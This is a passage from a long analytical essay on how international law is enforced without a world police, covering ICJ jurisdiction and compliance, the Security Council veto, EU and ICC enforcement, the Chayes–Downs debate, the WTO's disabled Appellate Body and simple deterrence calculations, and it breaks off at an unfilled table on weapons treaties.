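Medieval Iceland only partly supports Kelsen's account, since its courts came first but its executive came from the king of Norway. Bandeira Galindo objects that Kelsen had little evidence for his history and assumed that all law was heading toward the modern European state. Kelsen also took the parallel very literally. Edwards (2025), in *Hans Kelsen, international law and the 'primitive' legal order*, shows that he supported it with the idea that an embryo repeats the evolution of its species, which biologists have since rejected. Kelsen largely dropped the evolutionary argument after 1945.

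Even if the history is right that courts can come before police, it doesn't show that courts can keep the peace until police exist. By 1960 Kelsen himself doubted that law could pacify a primitive community. The conditions he considered primitive included the lack of a central executive as well as the lack of compulsory courts, so creating the court would have removed only one of them.

Patrono (2014) notes in *Hans Kelsen* that Kelsen had been calling for a court-centred order since 1934, but that the UN Charter did not adopt it. The UN's founders instead gave the power to act to the Security Council and made the court optional.

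### How a case reaches the World Court

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states on both sides have consented. All 193 UN members are parties to the court's statute, but this alone does not oblige any of them to answer a case.

A state can consent in several ways. Two governments can agree to bring a particular dispute to a court. A government can also accept compulsory jurisdiction in advance, so that others can sue it without asking again. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang report in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (2025) that 74 states have done this. Their consent applies only to disputes with one another, and pairs of these states make up only about 15 percent of the possible pairs among 193 states. Many of them also exclude certain subjects. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain currently accepts compulsory jurisdiction.

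In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The other six did not consent to be sued, so the cases against them did not go ahead. In 2016 the court dismissed the other three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the law, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued.

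Hundreds of treaties also let the court settle disputes about what they require. One of them, the Genocide Convention, let The Gambia sue Myanmar over the Rohingya, though no Gambian had been harmed. The judges reasoned that every party to the convention owes its duties to all the others. But a state that joins such a treaty consents only to rulings on disputes the treaty covers. When Ukraine sued Russia under the same convention in 2022, the Kremlin's spokesman replied that the court needed both sides' consent. Russia had consented by joining the convention, but in 2024 the judges decided that the convention did not allow them to rule on the invasion itself.

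### Why the Security Council has never enforced a judgment

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every member promises to comply with the court's decision in any case it is a party to. If a state breaks this promise, the other side can go to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary" recommend or decide on measures to enforce the judgment.

The drafters wanted the Council to be able to act when a state ignored a judgment, because that could create new tensions between states. They did not want to oblige it to act, so a winning state has only a right to ask the Council for action. Garay and colleagues report that the Council has never used this power, and they think the veto of the permanent members is an important reason.

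In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua then took the ruling to the UN Security Council. Eleven of the fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for compliance, but the United States, as a permanent member, vetoed it.

### How often states obey final judgments

Despite this, states carry out most of the court's final judgments, at least eventually. Constanze Schulte's *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (2004) found only four cases in which a state had openly and wilfully disregarded one. Some of those ended in partial compliance. Albania, for example, lost a case to Britain in 1949 over mines that had damaged British warships, and agreed to pay in 1992.

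Other lawyers reached similar conclusions with different samples and definitions. Colter Paulson studied judgments since 1987 and counted a state as complying if it accepted the judgment as final and carried it out reasonably and in good faith. Aloysius Llamzon looked for substantial compliance, even if imperfect. Heather Jones looked for defiance, which she defined as deliberate and unending rejection. In the most recent count, *Patience and Perseverance*, Webb sorted 20 judgments from about a decade.

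| Study | Judgments | What the author counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte (2004) | The court's record up to the early 2000s | Open, wilful disregard | Four cases |
| Paulson (2004) | 1987 to 2004, compared with 1946 to 1987 | Full compliance | 60 percent, down from 80 |
| Llamzon (2007) | Recent decisions | Substantial compliance | Almost all |
| Jones (2012) | Since the Nicaragua case | Unending defiance | No cases |
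| Webb | 20 from about a decade | Full, partial or no compliance | 5 full, 4 partial, 4 none; 5 required nothing |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a state can fall well short of full compliance without defying the court. The number of cases is also small. Paulson found five weak cases after 1987. If these are the 40 percent that fell short, his sample had only 12 or 13 judgments, and the drop from 80 to 60 percent would reflect only two or three cases.

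Compliance counts also depend on when researchers check, and an early check would have recorded both of the following cases as failures. In 1994 the court awarded Chad all of the Aouzou Strip, over which Chad and Libya had fought a war. Libya first rejected the ruling and reportedly sent in more troops, but after negotiations it withdrew them within months. Paulson still put this among the weaker cases because of later reports that Libyans had returned. Nigeria at first disputed the 2002 judgment that gave the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, then agreed on a settlement four years later.

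Some of Webb's ratings could also change. She rates Uganda as fully compliant with a judgment that requires it to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million in five yearly instalments, based on its payment of the first. Of the 13 judgments she rated as full, partial or no compliance, states complied fully with 38 percent and not at all with 31 percent, which is considerably worse than the older studies suggest.

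Courts do better in a larger comparison by the political scientist Paul Hensel and colleagues, who collected disputes over territory, rivers and sea areas, most of which never went before a judge. They found that states carried out binding decisions by courts and arbitrators more reliably than agreements they had negotiated on their own. A ruling can help a government that wants to end a border dispute without looking weak, because the government can blame the judges for the concession.

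### Emergency orders do much worse

The court can issue emergency orders, known as provisional measures, to protect one side's rights until it has decided the case. In 1999 it told the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, while Germany's case was pending. Arizona executed him anyway. The United States argued that such orders were not binding, but the court ruled in 2001 that they are.

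Since then, states have complied with only about half of these orders. The lawyer Matei Alexianu, who made this estimate in 2023, added that the rate had been falling as the court took on more controversial cases. Myanmar's armed forces have continued to attack the Rohingya despite an order in 2020. Russia rejected the order to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Garay and colleagues judge that Israel did not comply with any of three orders over Gaza in 2024. The court also issues these orders far more often than it used to. It issued eight in the year to July 2024, compared with ten in its first fifty years.

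An emergency order requires a government to stop what it is doing during a crisis, while a final judgment often comes years later, when the government may be ready to settle. Orders to halt a dangerous technology would nearly always be emergency orders, because the harm has to be prevented rather than compensated.

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop French nuclear tests in the Pacific, and it ordered France to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on their territory. France refused to take part in the case, went on testing in the atmosphere that year and the next, and withdrew its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction. It then announced that it would test underground. The case and the public protests may well have hastened that decision, but the court had no means of stopping the atmospheric tests that came before it.

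The court can at least ask governments what they are doing to comply with its orders. It ordered Myanmar to submit regular reports, and new reporting rules have been in force since February 2026. Reports make it harder for a government to ignore an order unnoticed, much as the merchants' judge made it harder to hide an unpaid award. They help less when the breach is already widely known, as Russia's was.

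### The cases that never come to court

States' good record of complying with final judgments comes from disputes that they were mostly willing to have judged. Paulson found that a state's willingness to appear before the court was directly related to its compliance. A government that expects to ignore a ruling it dislikes has strong reason to withhold consent, and its case then never enters the compliance statistics.

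Suppose governments would obey 90 percent of rulings on minor matters and 20 percent of rulings on vital security. If nine out of ten cases are minor, the court's compliance rate is 83 percent. If compulsory jurisdiction raised the share of security disputes to half, the rate would fall to 55 percent, even though no government had become less law-abiding. The percentages are invented, but the effect is real and may explain some of the recent decline in compliance.

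Llamzon suspects that the court's judges became more careful about which cases they accepted after the United States lost the argument over jurisdiction in the Nicaragua case and walked out. This would help explain why he found no open defiance of a final judgment in the two decades that followed.

Selection also works in the other direction. Diplomats settle many easy disputes out of court, so the cases that reach The Hague may be harder than average. But the record includes almost none of the disputes most likely to cause a major war, so we can learn little from it about how a nuclear power would respond to an order to give up a weapon it considered essential.

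This counts against Kelsen's optimism about arbitration. States rarely refused to carry out awards, partly because they chose which disputes to arbitrate, but his treaty would have taken that choice away.

### Could other states enforce the rulings?

Garay and colleagues want to get around the Security Council by letting every state enforce the court's decisions. Under international law, a state already owes some duties to all others, such as the duty not to commit aggression. They argue that the court can authoritatively identify these duties, and that states not involved in the dispute may then respond to a breach.

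They also make the bolder claim that obeying the court is itself a duty owed to everyone. The UN Charter forbids states to settle disputes by force, so they need a peaceful way to settle them, and a state that ignores the court damages this alternative for all the others. If so, any state could take countermeasures, which are peaceful acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation towards the offender. States could also act together through the UN General Assembly or vote against the offender's candidates for the court.

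Under the court's statute, a decision binds only the parties to the case, which is an obvious difficulty. Garay and colleagues reply that the losing state is still the only one that has to obey, and that the question is who it owes obedience to.

This proposal is legally ingenious because it keeps the self-help that Kelsen called primitive but makes states wait until a judge has ruled. It is much less certain that states would use the new right. A country that suspended trade with Russia over a ruling won by Ukraine would be like a merchant joining a boycott over somebody else's loss. Powerful states could use the right far more effectively than weak ones, and they already have other ways of applying pressure. The proposal would probably help most where many governments want to act but worry that it would be illegal.

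### The EU court and other people's money

The Court of Justice of the European Union has the compulsory jurisdiction that Kelsen wanted, so no member state can refuse to answer a case about EU law. The court has no police either, but it can impose fines, and a dispute over a Polish coal mine shows how the EU collects them.

The mine, at Turów, is near the Czech border. The Czech government sued Poland in February 2021, complaining that the mine was draining local groundwater. In May the court ordered Poland to stop digging until the case was decided. Poland refused because the mine fed a power station that it said the country needed. On 20 September the court fined Poland €500,000 for every further day of mining, and Poland refused to pay.

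The two governments settled in February 2022, and the Czechs dropped the case. By then the fine had run for 137 days and reached €68.5 million. The European Commission, the EU's executive, owed Poland much larger sums in EU funds, so it subtracted the fine from its payments. Poland challenged the deduction and lost in the EU's General Court in 2024.

The EU got the money without sending anyone to seize it. But Poland never stopped digging, and the dispute ended because of the settlement, not the order. A fine changes a government's behaviour only if it costs more than obeying would. The method also works only if the institution imposing the fine already pays the offender money, and no world body pays the great powers anything comparable.

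More often, EU law works through national judges. A judge who is unsure what EU law requires can ask the court in Luxembourg, and then has to apply the answer in an ordinary domestic judgment. In 1988 Britain's Parliament passed a law that shut Spanish-owned boats out of the country's fishing quotas. The owners sued in London, and after a ruling from Luxembourg, Britain's highest court suspended the law, so the government could not defy the ruling without defying its own courts. It eventually paid the owners £55 million.

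The International Court of Justice has no such help. In 2004 it ruled that the United States must review the convictions of a group of Mexican prisoners who had not learned of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. But in 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the ruling was not enforceable in American courts without a law from Congress. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, a few months later.

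Even in the EU, national judges do not always support international courts. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the EU's Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in a case about the European Central Bank. Still, a government usually finds it much harder to ignore its own judges than foreign ones.

### The International Criminal Court and arrests

Kelsen disliked that international law punished whole peoples, and the second half of *Peace through Law* calls for trials of the individuals responsible for wars. The International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002, tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The accused must normally be present at trial, and the court relies on governments to arrest them.

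By late 2025, the court had issued about 60 public arrest warrants, and a little over 20 of the suspects had ended up in its custody. About 30 were still free, and most of the rest had died.

Several member states of the International Criminal Court have let suspects go. South Africa allowed Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, to fly home from a summit in 2015, although one of its own courts had ordered the government to keep him in the country. Mongolia gave Vladimir Putin an official welcome in 2024. In 2025 Hungary received the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and announced that it was leaving the court. Italy arrested a Libyan prison chief the same year and then flew him home on a government plane. The court's judges ruled that all four countries had broken their obligations, but none of the suspects went to The Hague as a result.

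Arrests tend to happen when they suit the government in power. The Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, in March 2025, after his family fell out with his successor. Ivory Coast surrendered Laurent Gbagbo in 2011, after he lost a civil war to the rival who replaced him. A leader who still controls the police is unlikely to be arrested for the court while he stays in his own country.

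The United States, which has never joined the International Criminal Court, has gone further than refusing to cooperate with it. In February 2025 President Donald Trump authorised sanctions over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and by the end of that year his administration had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors. The sanctions freeze any property they have in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them. Many foreign banks also avoid people under sanctions, because the banks depend on access to dollars. A hostile government can therefore punish the court's judges more easily than the judges can punish its officials.

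### When the state itself is missing

All three courts depend on things that only a working state can provide. The EU court needs national judges whom governments obey. The International Court of Justice needs governments that can withdraw troops and pay compensation, and the International Criminal Court needs police who can find suspects and hand them over. This support may be missing because a powerful state refuses to provide it or because a state has collapsed.

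Libya was in the second position after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his son Saif al-Islam, and a militia from the town of Zintan captured him that November. The new government in Tripoli wanted to try him itself. In 2013 the court's judges refused to leave the case to Libya, partly because the government could not get him from the militia. They could still order Libya to hand him over, but the government did not hold him, and the militia that did was not a party to any treaty. The militia kept him for several more years and then released him.

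## How are treaties enforced without a world police?

Most treaty violations never reach a court. The other parties have to decide for themselves whether to respond. They can stop meeting their own obligations, impose a penalty, exclude the violator, or ask the UN Security Council to act, but nearly all of these options have disadvantages for them too.

### What states can do to one another

Reciprocity means keeping a promise only while the other side keeps its own. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), one party to a two-party treaty can suspend or end it if the other commits a serious breach. Reciprocity works well when each side gives the other the same kind of thing. If France stopped letting Canadian airliners land, Canada could turn away French ones the next day.

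Governments also look at what their partners do before they take on an obligation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an agreement that lets governments add common rules against tax avoidance to many two-party tax treaties at once. Each government lists the treaties it wants to change, and a treaty changes only if both partners list it. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) found that governments listed 96 percent of treaties when the partner had listed them, and 44 percent when the partner had not. Some of this gap may exist because both partners had the same reasons for listing a treaty or leaving it out.

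Reciprocity doesn't work when retaliation would hurt the wrong people. If one government tortures its prisoners, another can't reasonably respond by torturing its own. If a country breaks a pollution treaty, a neighbour that pollutes in return harms everyone who kept the treaty.

Retaliation avoids this problem by imposing an unrelated penalty, such as a tariff or a freeze on bank accounts. The injured state can target something the offender cares about, but it usually loses trade or money itself, and the offender may retaliate too.

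Reputation can help enforce treaties because those not involved in a broken agreement may refuse to make new ones with the government that broke it. This effect tends to be narrow. Lenders, for example, mostly care whether a government pays its debts, and a government that jails journalists may still pay on time.

All three methods require someone to find out about the breach. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points out that scholars credited international institutions with supplying this information but made little effort to explain how. The arrangements differ a lot. Inspectors visit nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas human rights bodies depend heavily on reports from the governments they monitor.

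### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council has powers that no other international body has. Once it finds a threat to peace, it can authorise military force and order every UN member to cut trade or diplomatic ties with a country. These orders bind even members that disagree, so the Council is supranational. But it has no army. The UN's founders expected members to provide troops under special agreements, but no member has ever made one.

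The Council worked roughly as intended after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It imposed a trade embargo within four days, and in November it authorised states to use force if Iraq had not left by 15 January. When Iraq stayed, a coalition under American command drove it out.

A decision of this kind needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. Under the Charter, a country involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Any of these five permanent members can therefore veto sanctions or force against itself. In February 2022, the day after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Russia vetoed a resolution telling it to withdraw.

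Permanent members also protect their allies. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which examines past security agreements for lessons about AI, notes that the agencies responsible for nuclear and chemical inspections can only report violations to the UN Security Council. The Council deadlocked over Syria's use of chemical weapons because Russia supported the Syrian government.

The veto stops the Council from voting for a war against a nuclear power, and without it the great powers would probably never have joined the UN. But because of the veto, the Council also cannot enforce anything against the countries with the largest arsenals.

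States can impose sanctions without the UN Security Council's approval. After the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and stopped buying most Russian oil. China and India bought more of Russia's oil, and the war continued. Researchers have studied economic sanctions for almost four decades and still do not agree on what makes them succeed.

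### Do governments break treaties on purpose?

The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought the focus on punishment was a mistake because governments seldom set out to break a treaty. They thought violations more often happen because the text is unclear, the government lacks the money or staff to do what it promised, or circumstances change faster than it can adapt. A poor country that fails to report its emissions may have nobody trained to measure them, and a fine would leave it with even less money to hire someone.

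Chayes and Chayes, whose approach is known as the managerial school, recommended clearer rules, better ways to settle disagreements, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. Openness also deters some cheating, because a government can expect to gain less from a breach it thinks others will discover. Chayes and Chayes also distrusted sanctions because only major powers can impose them, usually on weak countries, and because one retaliation can set off a long series of others.

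Many treaties now have committees that take up a country's failure to comply without a lawsuit, ask what went wrong and suggest remedies. Most of these committees have no power to punish. Foster and Voigt (2024) describe them in *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* and find that the environmental committees have become softer over time. This may be because help works better than punishment, but governments also have an obvious reason to prefer a committee that cannot penalise them.

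Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply and that enforcement is rare, but disputed that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagined a school board member whose district has cut back on orchestra rehearsals. She finds about as many mistakes at fifteen of its concerts as at fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are unnecessary. But she has not checked whether her own district's orchestras switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments choose what to commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break.

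So a compliance rate means little unless we also know how hard the treaty was to keep. Downs and his co-authors called this the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A country's promise to cut pollution by 20 percent is very shallow if factory closures already under way would have cut it by 19 percent.

They illustrated the argument with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5 percent, a threat to suspend it for two periods is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat never to cooperate again cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The rising need for punishment matters more than that exact figure, which depends on the payoffs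 they assumed and on countries that value the next period at 0.95 times the current one.

In this model, the punishment has to harm the offender at least as much as the offense benefited it. The punishment does not have to match the victim's loss, and a response in kind may be too weak even if it seems fair.

Downs and colleagues also found that most arms control treaties with little enforcement required little. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, roughly froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels. The second, in 1979, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Later treaties made real cuts, but the Soviet system was collapsing by then, so it is hard to say how much the treaties contributed.

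### How could anyone tell who is right?

Compliance rates cannot settle the argument, because both sides expect them to be high. Chayes and Chayes (1993) also argued, in *On compliance*, that nobody can establish the general level of compliance empirically. Evidence about breaches is more useful. If the managerial school is right, breaches should come mainly from governments that misunderstood the rules or could not follow them, and should stop when those governments get help. If Downs is right, capable governments should also break clear rules when they have something to gain.

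The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, mostly supports Downs. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent heavier than declared. Neither navy had misread the treaty or lacked the skill to build a smaller ship. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons each, above the 33,000-ton limit for such ships. Their case is less clear because the Americans relied on another clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against bombs and torpedoes.

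A more recent case is the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution in Europe. Several countries missed their targets even though the protocol's language was clear and governments had enough time. Countries with more political capacity complied no better than others. None of the three managerial explanations fits this case well, but that doesn't show that a penalty would have worked.

Comparing treaties with equally demanding rules but different penalties would be better still. Such comparisons are rare, because negotiators choose the rules and the penalties together. Downs and his co-authors observed that trade rules and European integration both became more demanding as their enforcement grew stronger. This fits their prediction, but it might only mean that negotiators believed enforcement worked. A treaty whose rules stayed the same while its enforcement changed would be a more convincing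 test, and the World Trade Organization has provided something close to one since 2019.

### Shutting outsiders out of the market

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argued that people who dismiss international law for its lack of police have too narrow an idea of enforcement, because law can also work by denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation and membership. They found this method in medieval Iceland and in the law of the Catholic Church, which could deny a person the sacraments. Iceland is an imperfect example of enforcement without violence, since anyone could kill an outlaw there.

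Outcasting requires more of members than disapproval, because they must withhold particular benefits under rules they agreed on beforehand. *Outcasting* (2011), Hathaway and Shapiro's summary for the law blog Opinio Juris, distinguishes this from simple shaming or shunning.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have gone on making CFCs and sold them to everyone else. The treaty therefore required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. It also restricted trade in products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members could avoid these restrictions by showing that they followed the treaty's rules.

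The effect of such a ban depends on how many countries have already joined. Suppose a country has 100 equal trading partners, gains 30 by staying out of the treaty, and loses 1 for each partner that has joined. It will join once more than 30 partners have. Each new member increases the loss to countries that stay out. But the treaty may never get started, because a ban by the first few members does little harm to anyone outside it.

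Every UN member eventually joined the ozone treaty, and countries have phased out about 98 percent of the chemicals it covers. The trade limits helped, as did a fund that rich members set up in 1990 to pay poorer countries' costs. Chemical companies had also found substitutes.

Downs and his co-authors considered the Montreal Protocol shallow. They cited the economist Scott Barrett, who wrote in 1994 that it might not have achieved much more than countries would have separately, and they noted that most of the early cuts came before ratification. This criticism is reasonable for the original treaty, which required members to halve their use of CFCs, but less fair to the later amendments, which required members to stop using them.

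Russia's case fits neither theory neatly. In 1995 Russia warned that it could not meet the deadline to stop production. The other members arranged money to help close its factories, as Chayes and Chayes would have advised, but also restricted where it could export the chemicals. Russia ended production in 2000. It is difficult to say whether the money or the export restrictions mattered more. Trade bans under the treaty were rare, but this does not prove they were unimportant, because countries may have complied to avoid them.

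Barrett and his co-authors have since written in Project Syndicate (2024) that voluntary climate promises have been mostly hollow and that narrow, binding agreements work better. Trade limits are easier to apply under a narrow agreement, because customs officers can recognise a tank of refrigerant but can't tell from a shirt how much coal was burned to make it.

Those customs officers work for states. Merchants and clans can also exclude people, but they cannot close a border. Opinio Juris' *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro’s Outcasting* (2011) objected that the theory assumes sovereignty will remain the foundation of international law. We can therefore learn little from outcasting among states about a world without them.

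### The World Trade Organization without its appeal judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which governments founded in 1995, combines outcasting with a court. A member that thinks another has broken the trade rules can ask a panel of experts to judge the case. If the accused member loses and does not change its policy, arbitrators decide how much harm the policy is causing. The winner may then raise tariffs on the loser's goods by an equivalent amount, but the WTO itself collects no penalty.

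Under GATT, the older trade agreement, the losing government could veto a ruling against it and any retaliation, and members authorised sanctions only once. Under the later WTO rules, a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. Downs and colleagues believed that governments would not have accepted the more demanding trade rules of the 1990s without this change.

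The threat of retaliatory tariffs sometimes worked well. In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The WTO ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, many from states that mattered in the next election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December.

Small countries have less success. Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators authorised retaliation worth up to $21 million a year. Taxing imports from the United States would mainly have raised prices for Antiguans, and the United States kept the restrictions. Retaliation is also limited to the harm a violation causes, while Downs's condition concerns what the violator gains. If a tariff is worth 150 to the government that imposes it and costs foreign exporters 100, a penalty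 of 100 still leaves that government better off keeping it. The WTO also doesn't normally penalise harm done before the ruling, so a government can break the rules for a while and then stop without penalty.

Losing governments could appeal to the Appellate Body, which was supposed to have seven judges and needed three for each case. The United States complained that the judges had gone beyond their powers, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. From December 2019 there were too few judges to hear new appeals, and the last judge's term ended a year later. Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body with no judges.

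More than fifty WTO members, including the EU and China, have agreed to let arbitrators hear appeals in their disputes with one another. The United States has not joined them, and in 2026 it blocked the selection of Appellate Body judges for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

In 2022, WTO members promised a fully working dispute system by 2024, but they missed the deadline. The WTO (2026) reported in October that the current reform talks have four tracks: decision-making, foundational issues, development and a level playing field. Dispute settlement has no track of its own. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) describes the talks as having many ideas but, so far, little prospect of agreement.

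Countries still bring cases. On 24 November 2026, members considered Brazil's request for a panel on extra American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the empty court. The United States imposed the duties under a law that lets it investigate foreign trade practices and decide alone how to respond. Kelsen called this arrangement, in which each state judges its own case, primitive.

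The loss of the appeal judges is a fairly good test of the two theories, because most of the trade rules stayed the same. Trade did not collapse, and the WTO estimated in 2025 that about 72 percent of world goods trade still took place on its ordinary terms, down from about 80 percent before. Chayes and Chayes could cite the share that remained as support for their theory, while Downs could cite the decline. But the country that disabled the court was also raising its tariffs for other reasons, so we cannot tell how much of the decline came from weaker enforcement.

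### What happened when researchers combined the studies

Steven Hoffman, a Canadian lawyer and health researcher, led a review of whether treaties achieve their aims, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, he explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, his co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

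The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour, pollution and trade, so to compare them the team converted each result to a Z-statistic and recorded whether it went in the direction the treaty intended. A Z-statistic is normally an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. A small effect measured precisely can therefore score higher than a large one measured roughly. This may make trade treaties look more effective than they are, because trade economists often have decades of data on thousands of pairs of countries.

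| Field or type of clause | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Consistent effects in the intended direction |
| Environment, human rights, humanitarian, maritime, security | No measurable effect overall |
| Enforcement clauses, outside trade and finance | Linked to better results |
| Complaint, oversight and transparency clauses, outside trade and finance | Not linked to better results |

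The team defined an enforcement clause as one that provides for a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion as examples, and conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without such a clause. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan for the review, already listed comparisons by field and by enforcement mechanism, so the team did not choose these comparisons after seeing the data.

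The finding about enforcement clauses favours Downs, and the finding about transparency counts against Chayes and Chayes. But Downs's point about selection also applies here. Governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep, and those treaties would do better even if the penalties had no effect.

Trade treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement clause, which seems to contradict Downs. The likely reason is that each country controls its own tariffs and can raise them again if a partner cheats, so there is a threat of retaliation even without a clause.

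The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with studies linking it to poorer human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences afterwards. The convention's effect is also hard to measure because every UN member except the United States has joined, leaving almost no non-members for comparison. "No measurable effect" can also mean that the studies were too few or too weak to detect one.

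The review also found larger effects when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Hoffman takes this as a sign that negotiation itself changes how governments behave. It could equally mean that governments sign treaties when they are already changing their behavior. Treaties among fewer countries also seemed to work better, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

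A newer study, *Decisions at the end of the world* (van Elteren, 2026), suggests that this kind of review misses part of what treaties do. It traced 793 decisions that governments made between 1961 and 2025 under the Antarctic Treaty, which reserves the continent for peace and science. Nobody enforces these decisions and any full member can block a new one, yet governments keep the rules up to date. They must begin reviewing plans for protected areas at least every five years, and of 84 measures containing such plans, only 8 went twelve years without being revised or replaced.

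This is good evidence for Chayes and Chayes, who would expect governments to follow a clear rule without any threat when the task is manageable. It also fits Downs's suspicion that the tasks are easy. Every binding measure since 2015 has concerned a particular site. A 2005 agreement on who pays for environmental damage is still not in force, and in 2026 China, with Russian support, blocked special protection for the emperor penguin. Van Elteren warns that governments can keep a set of rules in good order while it fails to achieve its aims.

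### When no penalty is large enough

Suppose a government gains G by breaking a treaty, the others detect the breach with probability p, and they then impose a penalty that costs it F. The expected penalty is p × F, so a government that cares only about its expected gain will keep the treaty if

p × F > G, or F > G / p

With a gain of 100 and a detection chance of 0.4, the penalty has to be more than 100 / 0.4 = 250. If the members often disagree about whether to act, the penalty has to be even higher.

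| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed, if members always impose it | Penalty must exceed, if they impose it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 111 | 222 |
| 0.4 | 250 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The Security Council almost certainly won't penalize an offender that has an ally with a veto on the Council. No penalty on paper, however severe, is then enough to deter that offender.

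The calculation so far assumes that the offender keeps its gain after others find out. If they can take the gain away, the offender gets 100 only in the 60 percent of cases when it escapes detection, for an average of 60. Any penalty above 60 / 0.4, or 150, is then enough to deter it. Inspectors therefore help the treaty more if they find a factory when it is half-built and someone can still dismantle it than if they find it finished.

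A government has more to gain from cheating if it fears that its rival is cheating too. Suppose a new weapon is worth 100 to a government, but it also sees a 50 percent chance that its rival is secretly building the same weapon, and it would lose 300 by coming second. Cheating then avoids an expected loss of 150 on top of the gain of 100, so the penalty has to exceed 250 / 0.4, or 625. Reassuring this government about its rival could be easier than finding a penalty that large.

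States can impose only limited penalties on one another short of war. If the worst available penalty is a loss of 1,000 to the offender and the chance of detection is 0.4, other states can deter breaches worth up to 400 to the offender. They can deter a breach worth 500 by raising the chance of detection above one half. But if the breach gives a decisive military or economic lead that the offender values at 2,000, even certain detection would not deter it.

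A decisive lead also protects the offender from punishment. A state that could destroy its rivals' forces can threaten anyone who joins the sanctions, and a state that controls a product everybody needs can stop supplying its customers before they act. Suppose gaining the lead reduces the worst penalty from 1,000 to 100. If the others have a 10 percent chance of detecting the breach before it succeeds and a 30 percent chance of detecting it afterwards, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 100, or 130. Without that reduction, it would be 400.

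The time members have to notice a breach therefore matters as much as how severely they can punish it. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, had been rising since about 2012. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, emissions fell, and the ozone layer's recovery was only briefly delayed. A similar six-year delay in detection would be far too long if a secret weapons programme could succeed in three.

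## How well have nuclear, chemical and biological weapons been controlled?

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body take over the most dangerous materials and factories from governments, so that the world would have more time to notice a secret weapons programme. The proposal failed, and governments later agreed on three treaties that leave the materials with states and rely on inspectors to very different degrees.

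| | What it bans | Who inspects | Who judges a breach | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
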